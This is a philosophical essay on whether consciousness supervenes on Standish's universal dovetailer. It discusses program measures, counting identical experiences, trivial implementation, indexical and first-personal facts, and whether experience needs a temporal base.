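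The supervenience test still has some use if a claim about grounding implies a claim about supervenience, and Bennett says most philosophers think that every genuine kind of determination does. But it matters which supervenience claim is implied. If the dovetailer grounds Alice's toothache, then anything that matches the dovetailer must also contain her toothache. This claim takes the whole dovetailer as the bearer, and Standish's pair doesn't refute it. It doesn't imply that everyone in the dovetailer has a toothache. Computationalists can therefore reasonably appeal to grounding, but they can answer Standish without it by specifying what has the experience and what the base is.

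### The physics that observers see

Standish seems to contradict himself. He denies that consciousness supervenes on the dovetailer, but he concludes that, if computationalism is true and we live in a multiverse, "physics is entirely determined by the properties of universal computation". He means the physics that observers experience, so if the dovetailer determines that physics, it apparently determines something about experience.

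He bases this conclusion on the claim that the dovetailer's hardware doesn't matter. Every experience occurs inside the dovetailer with a certain measure, or weight, and what we experience is in effect a random draw from all of them. We should therefore expect an experience with a high measure. The laws we observe would come from these measures, and we could learn nothing about the hardware from those laws.

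Standish defines the measure in an appendix. He groups together programs that are counterfactually equivalent for their first k steps. A group α then has the measure

μ(α) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) · u_p(α)

where the sum runs over all programs p, ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and u_p(α) is 1 if p eventually emulates a program in the group and 0 if it never does. Short programs count for more.

For example, suppose Alice's present state corresponds to a group α that splits at the next step into β, where her toothache continues, and γ, where it stops. Suppose also that only three programs emulate anything in α. A 3-bit program leads to β, a 4-bit program leads to γ, and a 5-bit program runs both.

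| Group | Sum of weights | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| α, the present state | 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 | 7/32 |
| β, the toothache continues | 1/8 + 1/32 | 5/32 |
| γ, the toothache stops | 1/16 + 1/32 | 3/32 |

The odds are 5 to 3 that the toothache continues. (The ratios to α are 5/7 and 3/7, which add up to more than 1 because the 5-bit program counts in full for both outcomes. They would need rescaling before anyone could treat them as probabilities.)

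The measure can depend on the dovetailer without conflicting with the argument, because it belongs to the dovetailer as a whole. Which experience someone has is a fact about one observer, and this fact does not supervene on the dovetailer. Similarly, the contents of a lottery drum fix the odds for every ticket holder, but not which ticket a given person holds.

This removes the contradiction but narrows the meaning of "physics". Some observers in the dovetailer see strange things, such as Kellett's version of himself who floats around the room. The physics that observers see therefore varies while the dovetailer stays the same, so by Standish's own argument it can't supervene on the dovetailer. The dovetailer can fix only the odds. Standish adds that the measure generally can't be scaled to a total of 1 over all observers' moments, because the sum is infinite, but that the ratio between a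 moment and its successor is well defined. The dovetailer therefore fixes a rule that gives the odds of what comes next from any present conscious state. The same rule applies to Alice and Bob, who start from different states.

It is also doubtful that the measure is the same for every universal machine and every dovetailer, as Standish claims. His proof expresses the measure in terms of itself and some coefficients, which he says depend only on how the programs are grouped. But the coefficients contain program lengths, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If the coefficients change with the language, two dovetailers could contain the same experiences but give them different probabilities. Physics would then depend on the choice of dovetailer as well as on universal computation.

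### What a dualist can reject

A dualist about consciousness can deny that the trace fixes the total of experiences in every possible world. *The Conscious Mind* (Chalmers, 1996) distinguishes logical supervenience, which covers every logically possible world, from natural supervenience, which covers only worlds that obey our laws of nature. For example, the pressure of a mole of gas supervenes naturally on its temperature and volume, but not logically, because the constant in the gas law could have been different.

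Chalmers thinks that consciousness very likely supervenes naturally on the physical, but he argues that it doesn't supervene logically. In his view, it is logically possible for a creature to be physically identical to a conscious person but have no experience. He also argues that running an appropriate program gives rise to a mind. Such a dualist can say yes to the doctor, as long as laws of nature connect computation with experience. In worlds without those laws, the trace would be the same, but Alice's thread would involve no toothache. The global claim would therefore fail if it covered every logically possible world, but it could still hold among worlds with our laws.

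Some less controversial possibilities would also be counterexamples to the global claim. Chalmers imagines a world physically identical to ours but with extra angels made of ectoplasm. If angels with minds that no program could run are possible, a world could have the same trace as ours but more experiences. For the physical case, Chalmers requires only that the positive facts about our world also hold in any world with the same base. If we change the global claim in the same way, extra angels don't count against it, but a world with Alice's thread and no toothache still does.

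To reject global supervenience, a dualist needs two worlds with the same trace but different experiences. Standish's argument doesn't support the dualist, because its two observers, Alice and Bob, are in the same world.

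## Can consciousness supervene on a part of the computation instead of the whole?

Standish accepts that consciousness supervenes on some of the computations the dovetailer runs. Alice's experience would then depend on the thread that runs her, not on the rest of the trace. We can state this exactly using the groups of programs that Standish uses to define his measure.

Programs whose first k steps are counterfactually equivalent form a class, so every program belongs to exactly one class. For each program p, the indicator u_p is a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each class that has a member p eventually emulates. Standish remarks that most programs have a 1 only for their own class. Interpreters, which run other programs, can have more, and a universal dovetailer has a 1 for every class.

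Here are some rows for three of the classes:

| Program | Alice's class | Bob's class | Adder's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's program | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's program | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A program that adds numbers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A simulated classroom with Alice and Bob in it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The universal dovetailer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows that the program runs Alice and not Bob, while the dovetailer's row is all ones whichever of them we are asking about. If consciousness supervenes on the class, a function f can assign the toothache to Alice's class and the music to Bob's. This avoids the contradiction that refuted supervenience on the whole dovetailer.

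Standish's argument applies to the simulated classroom just as it does to a real one, because the simulation contains two people with different experiences. The simulation is not a dovetailer, so his phrase "non-dovetailing computations" is too broad. A computationalist has to say that Alice's consciousness supervenes on only the part of the simulation that runs her brain.

In the thread that LizR started, Quentin Anciaux and Brent Meeker disagreed about whether consciousness can supervene on part of a computation. Anciaux held that if a world is a computation, its conscious parts are subprograms that can be isolated. Such a subprogram gets all its information through an interface, so it can't tell a rerun with identical inputs from the original. Meeker agreed that the subprogram could run alone, but he believed that its thoughts get their meaning from their context, which might have to include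 evolutionary history. If Meeker is right, the smallest part of the computation that determines what Alice is thinking about may be an entire simulated world, which Bob may share. The supervenience base would then also have to include her place in that world.

### Infinitely many threads for one state

Infinitely many threads share Alice's present conscious state and later diverge. Her toothache continues in some members of her class, α, and stops in others, so α doesn't determine what she will feel next, even though each program is deterministic. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. Standish compares it to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe as a whole evolves deterministically but observers can't predict which outcome they will see. He thinks even an omniscient god couldn't know what Alice will experience next, because the question doesn't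 specify which future Alice it is about.

Supervenience is compatible with this as long as it concerns the present state. The members of α match one another on every input for k steps, so computational supervenience implies that they have the same experience over those steps. Alice's next experience does not supervene on α, because two threads can match up to step k and differ afterwards. Computationalism doesn't require it to, just as it doesn't require the state of Alice's brain at noon to determine how she feels at one o'clock if someone might give her an aspirin in between.

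How we define the class matters, because supervenience holds trivially if the class contains every computation that shares Alice's history of conscious states. Two observers with different conscious states then belong to different classes by definition, and we would get the same result by sorting anything else according to the experience that accompanies it. Standish's classes avoid this problem because they are defined only by steps and inputs.

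But these classes are narrower than a computationalist would want. Suppose a version of Alice's program does nothing on every second step. It then takes 200 steps to reach the point in her life that the original reaches in 100. The two programs don't match step for step, so they fall into different classes, although a computationalist will presumably say that both produce the same toothache. The toothache therefore has many possible bases, which are classes with different values of k, and supervenience allows this.

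### One toothache or many?

The dovetailer runs other dovetailers, so it runs Alice's program infinitely many times. Supervenience requires the toothaches in matching threads to be alike, but it leaves open whether the threads share one toothache or each have their own.

In LizR's thread in March 2015, Anciaux said that if someone reruns a conscious program with its recorded inputs, the second run must be as conscious as the first. Standish suggested that there might be exactly one sequence of conscious moments, however many times the program runs. Anciaux replied that this contradicts physical supervenience. He said that under that thesis, a particular physical run generates the experience, so N runs generate N experiences. He compared the conscious program to an ordinary program in a virtual machine, which really does run again each time someone restarts it with the same inputs.

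Stathis Papaioannou agreed with Standish. He argued that if two computers were running his mind, he couldn't know which one he was on, and it would make no difference to him if one stopped or a third started. He concluded that there is effectively one conscious moment, which ends only when all the computers stop.

Anciaux's objection requires a stronger principle than supervenience, namely that every physical run has an experience of its own. Anciaux thinks there are as many experiences as runs. Papaioannou thinks there is one experience if there is at least one run, and none otherwise. Both views are consistent with supervenience, because on either one the number of experiences can't differ without a physical difference. Meeker similarly objected at the time that supervenience doesn't forbid different substrates from producing the same effect.

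Bostrom (2006) pointed out this gap earlier, in *Quantity of experience*. He wrote that even if the mental supervenes on the physical, we still need to determine whether two physically identical systems ground one experience or two, and he argues that they ground two. The question matters ethically, because if copying a brain in severe pain added no pain, there would seem to be no moral objection to making the copy. It is separate from the question of how many people there are, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once. Bostrom also argues that a computer with unreliable components, or one that runs partly in parallel, could in some cases produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

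Papaioannou's argument shows that a person can't tell by introspection how many runs of the computation there are. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because his two experiences would also be indistinguishable to the person having them, so a person can't decide between the two views by introspection.

The answer affects how to understand first-person indeterminacy. If every run has its own experience, each Alice is on one thread with a fixed future. Her uncertainty is then just ignorance, and a god who knew which thread she was on could tell her what comes next. If matching runs share one experience, there is no fact about which thread is hers until the threads diverge. Standish's remark about the omniscient god seems to require the second view, which he also suggested in the discussion.

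Marchal said that both sides were right in a sense. If a hundred computers run his consciousness, it is one consciousness, but he would still rather have 1% of the runs become hellish than 99%. Meeker replied that if one run becomes hellish and the other 99 continue identically, there are only two streams of consciousness. He asked whether the chance of a hellish experience is then 1/2 or depends on the number of runs.

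Standish's measure ignores how often a program emulates a member of a class, because its indicator records only whether the program ever does. Suppose a single program runs a hundred copies of Alice, one of which goes to hell. The program adds the same weight, 2^(−ℓ(p)), to the hellish class as to the pleasant one, and so would a program of the same length in which 99 copies went to hell. (Other programs contribute too, so the total odds needn't be even.) Counting runs wouldn't work, because the dovetailer runs every program infinitely often and both counts would be infinite. But if our experience is a random draw, as Standish holds, and each run has its own experience, it is hard to see why a hundred runs should count for no more than one.

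### What makes the steps one thread?

So far we have assumed that the trace comes divided into threads. In the toy schedule, we know that entry 4,951 is Alice's because we know how the programmer arranged the steps, but someone could group the entries differently. Every state appears infinitely often in the trace because infinitely many programs begin by producing it. We could therefore assemble any sequence of states by taking the first from one program, the second from a later entry in another, and so on.

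A computationalist can't let us also choose freely what each state stands for, because we could then read Alice's own thread as a run of Bob's program. Her toothache and his music would then supervene on the same thread, and Standish's counterexample would apply again.

The same problem arises for physical objects. According to the philosopher Shagrir, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose one goes through states A, B and A, while a rock goes through three slightly different physical states, r1, r2 and r3. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2", the rock has also gone through A, B and A. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the WordStar word processor.

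If that is all it takes to run a program, and running the right program is enough for a mind, then the rock has Alice's toothache. In a 2006 reply to Marchal, Papaioannou listed three possible responses. We can reject computationalism, conclude that consciousness belongs to pure mathematics and doesn't supervene on physical processes, or accept that every physical process gives rise to every possible experience. On the last view, the dovetailer would not be special, because a rock would also contain every experience.

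Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's proof fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the computation it performs. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), he requires the system's causal structure to mirror the computation's formal structure, including transitions the system never actually makes. The labels for r1, r2 and r3 describe what the rock did, but give no reason to think it would have followed the automaton's rules from any other state. Chalmers also uses automata whose states have several components, and each component must correspond to something in the physical system.

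This may not be strict enough for the dovetailer. Brown suggests that finite automata of Chalmers's kind still have trivial implementations if they take no input. Neither the dovetailer nor the programs in the toy schedule take input. A finite stretch of Alice's life, with everything she sees and hears written into the program, seems to be the kind of case Brown means. Others doubt that unused transitions can matter to experience at all. Bishop argued this in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a direct reply to Chalmers.

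Shagrir worries instead that one system might perform several computations at once and so have several minds, which he thinks would undermine the view that the right computation is enough for a mind. A dovetailer unsurprisingly has several minds, because different steps run different people. Shagrir's worry is a problem for the view that consciousness supervenes on individual threads only if the same steps run two different people.

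### Labels and interventions

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) proposes two conditions that any computational property must meet for consciousness to depend on it. First, the property must not depend on an observer's labels. It must stay the same when we rename a system's variables without changing how the system behaves, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the x- and y-axes.

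The second condition is that interventions must reveal the system's organisation. An intervention sets a variable to a new value and lets the system continue from there by its own dynamics. The system must have several variables that constrain one another, and changing one must affect the others in a characteristic way. A strip of two metals that bends when heated meets the first condition, since it bends whatever we call it, but it fails the second because it has only one relevant variable. A recording also fails, because changing one of its intermediate states doesn't have the effects that the same change would have had in the original system.

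The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. A small neural network that settles into stored patterns meets both, but Ma and Kanai don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

On a machine that is actually running the dovetailer, an engineer can identify the threads by intervening. Suppose the engineer flips a bit in Alice's registers just after her hundredth step, which is at place 4,951. The next 99 steps belong to other programs and proceed as before, so the first step that can change is Alice's hundred-and-first, at place 5,051. Bob's hundredth step, immediately after it, is unaffected. Alice's thread is thus a group of steps that depend on one another, however they are labeled. A sequence assembled from unrelated programs fails this test, because changing one of its steps does not affect the next.

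Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, deny that physical facts can determine which computation a system performs. Their example is a logic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 0 volts means "true". Counterfactuals don't decide between the two readings, since each is correct for all four combinations of inputs.

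Under Ma and Kanai's first condition, consciousness can't depend on whether the gate computes AND or OR, because that depends on a label. But it could still depend on the pattern of voltages, which is the same under both readings. Standish's AND and OR programs also remain distinct. If one register is at 0 volts and the other at 5, the AND machine gives 0 volts and the OR machine gives 5, whichever voltage we call "true". Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that fewer consistent readings remain as a system becomes more complex, but they maintain that the computation is still relative to the chosen labels.

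They also object that the physical facts don't settle where a system ends or which physical differences count as different states, and this objection is harder to answer. Ma and Kanai concede that scientists have to make these choices, and claim independence from observers only once the choices are made. But they reply that such a choice, unlike a label, can be wrong, because interventions can fail to produce the effects it predicts. Bishop and Nasuto argue against a related view that locates computation in physical mechanisms. They say a good fit shows only that a description is apt, not that the system is a computer in itself. They think consciousness depends on metabolism and the self-maintaining organisation of living things. If they are right, neither the dovetailer nor any of its threads is conscious, and Standish's puzzle doesn't arise.

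Unclear boundaries are not much of a problem for someone who keeps computationalism. A real dovetailer needs a scheduler to select which computation runs next, and flipping a bit in it could disrupt both Alice and Bob. We could include the scheduler in Alice's supervenience base or leave it out. Even if we include it in both bases, Alice's still differs from Bob's because they contain different registers. The counterexample returns only if we draw the boundary around the whole machine.

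The level of detail is potentially a bigger problem. Ma and Kanai want the system's own dynamics to determine the level at which to describe it, and mention several possible criteria. One comes from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's integrated cause-and-effect structure and selects the single level of detail at which that structure is greatest. On a computer running the dovetailer, this might be the level of the chip's circuits. Since the same circuits run Alice and Bob, the two would then share a base again. Ma and Kanai don't commit to this criterion. A computationalist who wants to defend the threads needs a criterion under which one machine can contain many separate structures.

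### Intervening on a trace

Nobody can flip a bit in an abstract trace. Similarly, if we change the fifth digit of pi, we get a different number and learn nothing about how pi would have responded. Ma and Kanai require relations that a physical substrate realises, and explicitly exclude abstract relations among variables. By their definition, neither an abstract trace nor a thread within it can meet the second condition.

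Marchal could reply that the condition requires only facts about what would happen, and that these are mathematical facts that hold without anyone intervening. In LizR's thread, he described a computation as a universal machine, a program and a number of steps, and a record of it as a number that encodes a description of the run. A film of a computation shows descriptions of states one after another, but nothing in the film computes one state from the last.

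The machine's rules determine which state follows any given state, even one the program never reaches. Meeker added that the dovetailer has no mere counterfactuals, because every possibility occurs at some point and branches off from the thread.

This is a reasonable mathematical counterpart to intervention, but it needs the machine's rules, and the trace doesn't determine those. The dovetailer's run is a single path without inputs. Many sets of rules produce every state along that path but differ on states it never reaches, just as many formulas produce 2, 4, 8 but give different next terms. The program texts in the trace don't determine the rules, because what a text makes a machine do depends on the machine. The other branches don't determine them either, because we can treat one branch as what would have happened on another only if we assume the same rules apply to both. A computationalist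 who wants an abstract base should therefore choose Marchal's combination of machine, program and steps over the trace.

Putnam's problem of which computation a physical object performs does not arise with Marchal's base, because that base is the computation itself. Nobody has to separate Alice's thread from the rest of the dovetailer either, because her computation exists in arithmetic whether or not anyone defines a dovetailer. This position requires arithmetical realism and Marchal's further claim that such a computation can have an experience without any machine to run it.

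## Is the difference between two observers only a matter of which one is meant?

Alice could learn from a complete list of the dovetailer's threads that one thread runs a person with a toothache and another runs a person listening to music. She could not learn from the list that she is the one with the toothache, which she knows only because she feels it. Standish's remark that moving from Alice's consciousness to Bob's is "merely" an indexical change suggests that his counterexample depends on such facts about who one is. If so, it shows little about dovetailers in particular, because readers cannot learn from any description alone who they are.

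### The shopper and the two gods

An indexical such as "I" follows one rule, roughly "the person speaking", but refers to different people depending on who uses it. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes the rule as a function from contexts to contents. Alice's program and Bob's could contain identical instructions for using "I", but the word would still refer to Alice in her thread and to Bob in his.

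The philosopher John Perry argued that we can't replace words like "I" with descriptions. In his example, a shopper follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket and realises that someone is making a mess. The shopper stops to check their own cart only after realising "I am making a mess". Learning that the person with the torn bag is making the mess wouldn't help if the shopper didn't know whose bag was torn.

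The shopper doesn't know much about the supermarket, but David Lewis's example of two gods shows that the same problem can arise without such gaps in factual knowledge. In the version recounted in *The first-personal argument against physicalism* (List, 2023), one god lives on mountain A and the other on mountain B. Both know every non-indexical fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. Going over the facts again wouldn't help, because the facts are the same from both mountains. A god who saw snow beneath him might work out which mountain he was on, but only by using the indexical premise that the snow is beneath *him*.

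### Centred worlds

A possible world includes everything that is the case but doesn't mark anyone as "me". A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual and time, written (w, i, t). We can represent a non-indexical fact as the set of possible worlds where it holds, but we need a set of centred worlds to represent an indexical fact.

Let w be a world that contains the dovetailer, and t a time when Alice has a toothache and Bob is listening to music.

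| Sentence | At (w, Alice, t) | At (w, Bob, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has a toothache | True | True |
| Alice has a toothache | True | True |
| I have a toothache | True | False |
| I am Alice | True | False |

Any description D that does not single out an individual depends only on w, so it is the same in both columns. Examples are the dovetailer's trace, the position of every particle in the universe, and the list of threads. "I have a toothache" is true in one column and false in the other, so its truth does not supervene on D.

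The proof uses only the fact that the dovetailer contains two people who differ. The same reasoning applies to "now", since t is marked as well as i.

A base that marks an individual can avoid the problem. "My thread is carrying out certain steps" is true for Alice and false for Bob, so "I have a toothache" may well supervene on facts of that form. The multiple-domain definition of supervenience marks an individual by pairing an observer with a world, which is nearly a centred world.

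### Pain and music

The obvious objection is that a toothache and the enjoyment of music differ in kind, not only in who has them. If someone points at a white mug and then at another just like it, only which mug they mean changes. If they point at a red mug and then a blue one, the colours also differ, and would differ whether or not anyone pointed. Alice and Bob are like the red and blue mugs. The sentence "Alice and Bob have different experiences" contains no indexical and is true at every centre in their world.

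The objection shows that the indexical reply can't stand alone. Standish's example combines two differences, which other examples separate.

| Comparison | Kind of experience | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice with a toothache and Bob with music | Different | Different |
| Alice with a toothache and Alice had she taken an aspirin | Different | Same |
| Alice and an exact duplicate of her | Same | Different |

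The threads can account for the difference in kind, but not for the fact that this toothache is mine, if that is a fact.

In *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, Builes gives an example in which only the second difference is present. He imagines losing his memory and waking in a locked room in New York, while an exact duplicate, David\*, wakes in an identical room in Australia. He could know everything about both rooms and both people and still not know whether he was David or David\*. Examining his experience wouldn't help, because it is exactly like his duplicate's. If every run of Alice's program has its own experience, the dovetailer contains infinitely many people in this position. If matching runs share one experience, there is only one observer, so she doesn't have to find out which one she is.

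This creates a difficulty for Standish's view that consciousness supervenes on some of the computations the dovetailer runs but not on the dovetailer itself. If a change in which observer we mean counts as a difference in consciousness, supervenience also fails for two computers that each run only Alice's program, with an experience on each. "I am on the left-hand computer" is true for one Alice and false for the other, though the computation is the same. If such a change doesn't count, only the difference in kind remains, and the threads account for that.

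Standish could avoid this problem by holding that the two computers produce a single experience, as he suggested in the mailing-list discussion. This would protect programs that run only one person. But his exemption would then depend on how experiences are counted, which supervenience does not settle.

### Chalmers on being Chalmers

Chalmers discusses indexicals in *The Conscious Mind* because they threaten his claim that almost everything supervenes logically on the physical. What a speaker means by "water" or "my dog" depends partly on where the speaker is in the world, so the physical facts fix what these words refer to only once we add who is speaking. We can easily do this for other people by describing what each speaker's words refer to. Chalmers finds his own case harder, because the physical facts seem to leave out what he would express by saying "David Chalmers is me."

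Chalmers isn't sure whether "I am David Chalmers" states a fact or a tautology. Physics can explain why the sentence is true when he utters it, but he thinks that is a different matter. Explaining consciousness might explain why there are points of view, but it is hard to see how it could explain why a particular one is his, unless he were the only conscious being. He concludes that the indexical fact may have to be primitive, meaning that nothing else explains it.

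Chalmers worries about this much less than about consciousness, because he considers the indexical fact "thin" by comparison. His inventory of the world lists facts about experience and, separately, "perhaps" an indexical fact about his location. The toothache example depends on this separation, since the inventory includes what pain feels like whether or not it also includes "I am Alice".

Chalmers also tells a creation story that casts doubt on the indexical fact. God fixes the laws of nature, including any that connect physics with experience, then fixes the initial conditions, and finally decrees that there is nothing else. At no point could God fix which of the resulting people is Chalmers's "me". Chalmers takes this as another reason to be sceptical that there is such a fact, though one could instead conclude that the fact is beyond even God's power.

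### List's argument

The philosopher Christian List thinks there is such a fact and uses it to argue against physicalism, which he defines as the view that everything supervenes on the physical. His argument has three premises.

1. Some facts about subjective experience are first-personal and indexical.
2. Physical facts, as conventionally understood, are third-personal and non-indexical.
3. First-personal and indexical facts can differ even when every third-personal and non-indexical fact is the same.

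It follows that some facts about experience do not supervene on the physical. List treats first-personal facts as a special case of indexical ones. "It is currently the year 2024" is indexical but not first-personal, while "I am experiencing bright sunlight today" is both.

The argument doesn't require imagining a person's physical duplicate without consciousness, or inferring what is possible from what is conceivable. Premise 3 follows from the proof with centred worlds if first-personal facts exist. Premise 2 may have exceptions in physics, such as QBism, an observer-centred interpretation of quantum mechanics, but List does not consider these conventional physics.

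Some philosophers would instead broaden what counts as physical. Tim Crane and Robert Howell hold that nobody could learn certain physical facts from a book, because learning them requires having a certain experience or occupying a certain position in the world. List replies that this already gives up part of conventional physicalism. He adds that Howell considers his own view only superficially similar to indexical accounts of consciousness.

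The argument does not require the base to be physical. A program's steps, like the positions of particles, are the same from every point of view. If we replace "physical" with "computational" in premise 2, the argument implies that some facts about experience do not supervene on the dovetailer, on Alice's thread or on any other computation described without marking an observer.

List extends the argument to standard forms of dualism. Chalmers adds properties of experience to the physical ones, but a complete record of who has which experiences is still third-personal. It leaves open why one particular subject is me, which Benj Hellie calls the "vertiginous question". A dualist may answer that this is a brute fact. List accepts that it might have no explanation, but objects that a purely third-personal inventory still can't include it.

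### Is there a first-personal fact at all?

Premise 1 is the most disputed. On the mainstream view, when List says "I am seeing a bright red tomato", he states the same fact as someone who says "Christian is seeing a bright red tomato". That fact is third-personal, and the two sentences represent it differently.

List thinks this does not adequately capture the world as each of us finds it, and cites Giovanni Merlo for support. In *Subjectivism and the Mental*, Merlo argues that one's own mental states are metaphysically privileged over other people's, though only subjectively so. In a passage List quotes, Merlo imagines writing a book about the world as he found it, which would be incomplete if it left out that Giovanni is the main character.

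This argument is less persuasive than it first seems, because everyone could write such a book with themselves as the main character, and a third-personal theory predicts that they would. Alice puts herself at the centre because her brain or program receives signals from her tooth and not from Bob's. A defender of first-personal facts needs to show that explaining why each author thinks they are the main character still leaves something out.

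In later work that Builes quotes, Chalmers similarly argues that even in a fundamentally objective world, we should expect indexical truths that nobody could work out from the objective ones. Builes objects that the objective facts imply only that various people utter true sentences containing "I". He says these facts are compatible with there being no such person as *me*. He concludes that we shouldn't expect an objective world to contain any positive indexical facts, whether or not we could work them out.

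Centred worlds seem to favour Chalmers here. The centre of a centred world is always one of its inhabitants, so "I exist" is true at every centre. Once a world has inhabitants, there are indexical truths for each of them. Builes needs a standpoint from which all the objective facts hold but "I exist" is false, and his opponent can deny that any such standpoint exists.

Builes also responds that if we may dismiss first-personal facts because we can explain why people believe in them, we could dismiss consciousness the same way, since physical facts also explain why people say they are conscious. But the two cases differ. An explanation of why Alice says she has a toothache may leave out how the toothache feels. The fact that it is *hers* adds nothing to how it feels, because an exact duplicate would feel the same. So a person can consistently be a realist about pain and a sceptic about first-personal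 facts.

Another argument appeals to emotions. Builes imagines a hospital patient with no memories who hears over the intercom that one of two patients will have a very painful operation at noon, while the other, David, will not. At noon he feels no pain and says "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew that David would be spared, so he seems to be thankful for a first-personal fact.

Perry's example of the shopper suggests another explanation. Thinking "I am making a mess" made the shopper stop, though nothing else in the supermarket had changed. Similarly, the patient's relief may depend on how he represents the fact that David is spared, rather than on an extra fact. Perry did not think that his work on indexicals refuted physicalism, and *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness* (Perry 2001) defends a form of it against some of the best-known arguments from consciousness.

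### Fitting everyone into one world

First-personal facts also raise a problem, which DeBrota and List (2026) describe in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. Suppose reality includes both Alice's fact, "I have a toothache", and Bob's, "I don't have a toothache". If both hold without qualification in one coherent world, they contradict each other. Keeping only Alice's would avoid the contradiction, but it would make her the only subject with first-personal facts, which is a form of solipsism.

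DeBrota and List describe three ways to avoid the problem. Relationalists hold that such facts obtain only relative to a subject. Fragmentalists allow reality to consist of fragments that don't form a coherent whole. The third option is to give each subject their own world.

*The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (List 2022) develops the last option. It associates each subject with a "first-personally centred world", and these worlds all realise one shared third-personal world, which supervenes on them. If the dovetailer belongs to the shared world, it would supervene on its observers' worlds, which reverses the dependence that Standish asks about.

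The contradiction arises only if first-personal facts hold absolutely. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. A relationalist can say that "I have a toothache" holds relative to Alice and not relative to Bob, which is how the table of centred worlds already treats it. Relationalists and sceptics can therefore agree about every entry in the table. They disagree about whether the centre is part of reality or only part of how we represent it.

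### A question of location

A computationalist who is sceptical of further facts can treat "Which one am I?" like "Where is here?" A visitor needs a "you are here" arrow to use a town map, but the arrow doesn't add a fact about the town that its streets and buildings leave open. Similarly, the dovetailer's trace doesn't mark Alice as "me". When her program produces the thought "I am Alice", the thought is true because "I" refers to whoever is thinking it, and on this view there is nothing further to explain.

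Alice may not have a single location in the dovetailer, as a person in a town does. If matching runs share one experience, she is at infinitely many places in the trace. If every run has its own experience, she has one location, but she doesn't know which it is, just as Lewis's gods don't know theirs.

On this view, Standish is right that the trace doesn't determine whether "I have a toothache" is true, but the trace leaves out no fact about anyone's experience. Given computationalism, it determines that Alice has a toothache and that Bob is enjoying music. It doesn't determine which of them is "me", but that is no worse a defect than a map not showing where its reader is standing. The computationalist still needs the threads, or something like them, to explain why there is a toothache at Alice's location but not Bob's.

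Anyone who accepts List's argument must say that Standish's conclusion is true but too narrow, because some facts about consciousness fail to supervene on a thread, a brain or the physical universe as well as on the dovetailer. They must also reject the word "merely", since on their view an indexical change changes the facts. List's argument does not refute computational supervenience as a thesis about kinds of experience, because two systems that run Alice's program could still have exactly similar toothaches.

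First-personal facts would limit what a program can guarantee. Suppose a patient asks the doctor, "Will the person who wakes up be me?" A computationalist who thinks only location is at issue can answer by describing who will wake up, with which memories and experiences. Someone who believes in first-personal facts can accept that whole description and still think the question is open.

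## Must the substrate change in time when experience does?

When Alice's toothache stops, the dovetailer's trace does not change. This comparison involves only one observer, so it doesn't depend on which person we mean (although "now" is an indexical too). Standish loosely defines supervenience to mean that a change in the phenomenon must entail a change in the substrate. By that definition, an experience that changes could not supervene on the trace, or on anything else atemporal.

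### Change and difference

Something changes if it is one way at one time and another way later. Two things differ if they are unlike, even if neither exists in time. The loud and quiet passages of a printed score differ, but the score doesn't change between them. Standish defines supervenience in terms of change, then switches to difference without comment when he writes that a different experience "does not entail a difference in the universal dovetailer".

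Supervenience requires only a difference. To get from there to a change, we need a further assumption. Let A(t) be Alice's experience at time t, and B(t) the state of its base at t. Supervenience then implies:

B(t₁) = B(t₂) → A(t₁) = A(t₂)

If Alice is in pain at t₁ but not at t₂, then B(t₁) and B(t₂) must differ, which means that the base has changed. But writing B(t) presupposes that the base has states at times, and at the same times as the experience. The trace has only entries in an order. We can therefore replace the time t with a position s in Alice's thread:

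B(s₁) = B(s₂) → A(s₁) = A(s₂)

In the toy schedule, Alice has a toothache during steps 101 to 200 of her thread and feels fine during steps 201 to 300. The two stretches contain different steps, so the difference in experience comes with a difference in the base without anything having to change.

The counterexample returns if we take the whole trace as the base of both stretches, because Alice in pain and Alice feeling fine then share a base, just as Alice and Bob share their classroom. The problem comes from using the whole trace, not from the trace being timeless.

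### Experiences with dates

Maudlin gives a reason to accept the further assumption. He holds that a person's conscious state at a time depends entirely on their brain activity at that time. Stimulating a particular area of the brain can cause a pain then and there, and electroencephalograms show that types of mental activity go with types of brain activity at the same moment. He also thinks that a pain exists only in the event of someone's perceiving it. Whatever produces the pain must therefore be active during that event and form a causally connected whole. (He uses this premise in his argument about Olympia, a machine that replays a recording of a computation.)

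According to Maudlin, computationalists must believe that a machine running the right program supports an experience "during the time that the computation is taking place".

A base that meets these conditions consists of events with the same dates as the experiences. The trace is ordered but, like the expansion of pi, it has no events or dates. The mathematical theory of computation can't supply the dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that this theory deals with computation in the abstract and does not address how abstract computations relate to physical ones.

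Maudlin's evidence comes from brains, which exist in time. It shows that experience changes along with brain activity, but it can't settle whether experience could supervene on something without dates. A computationalist can also reproduce the evidence inside Alice's world. Suppose her program simulates her room, including a clock. Her toothache begins when the simulated clock reads 12:05, and her simulated neurons are active at the same simulated time. A simulated doctor who stimulated her brain would find what Maudlin describes.

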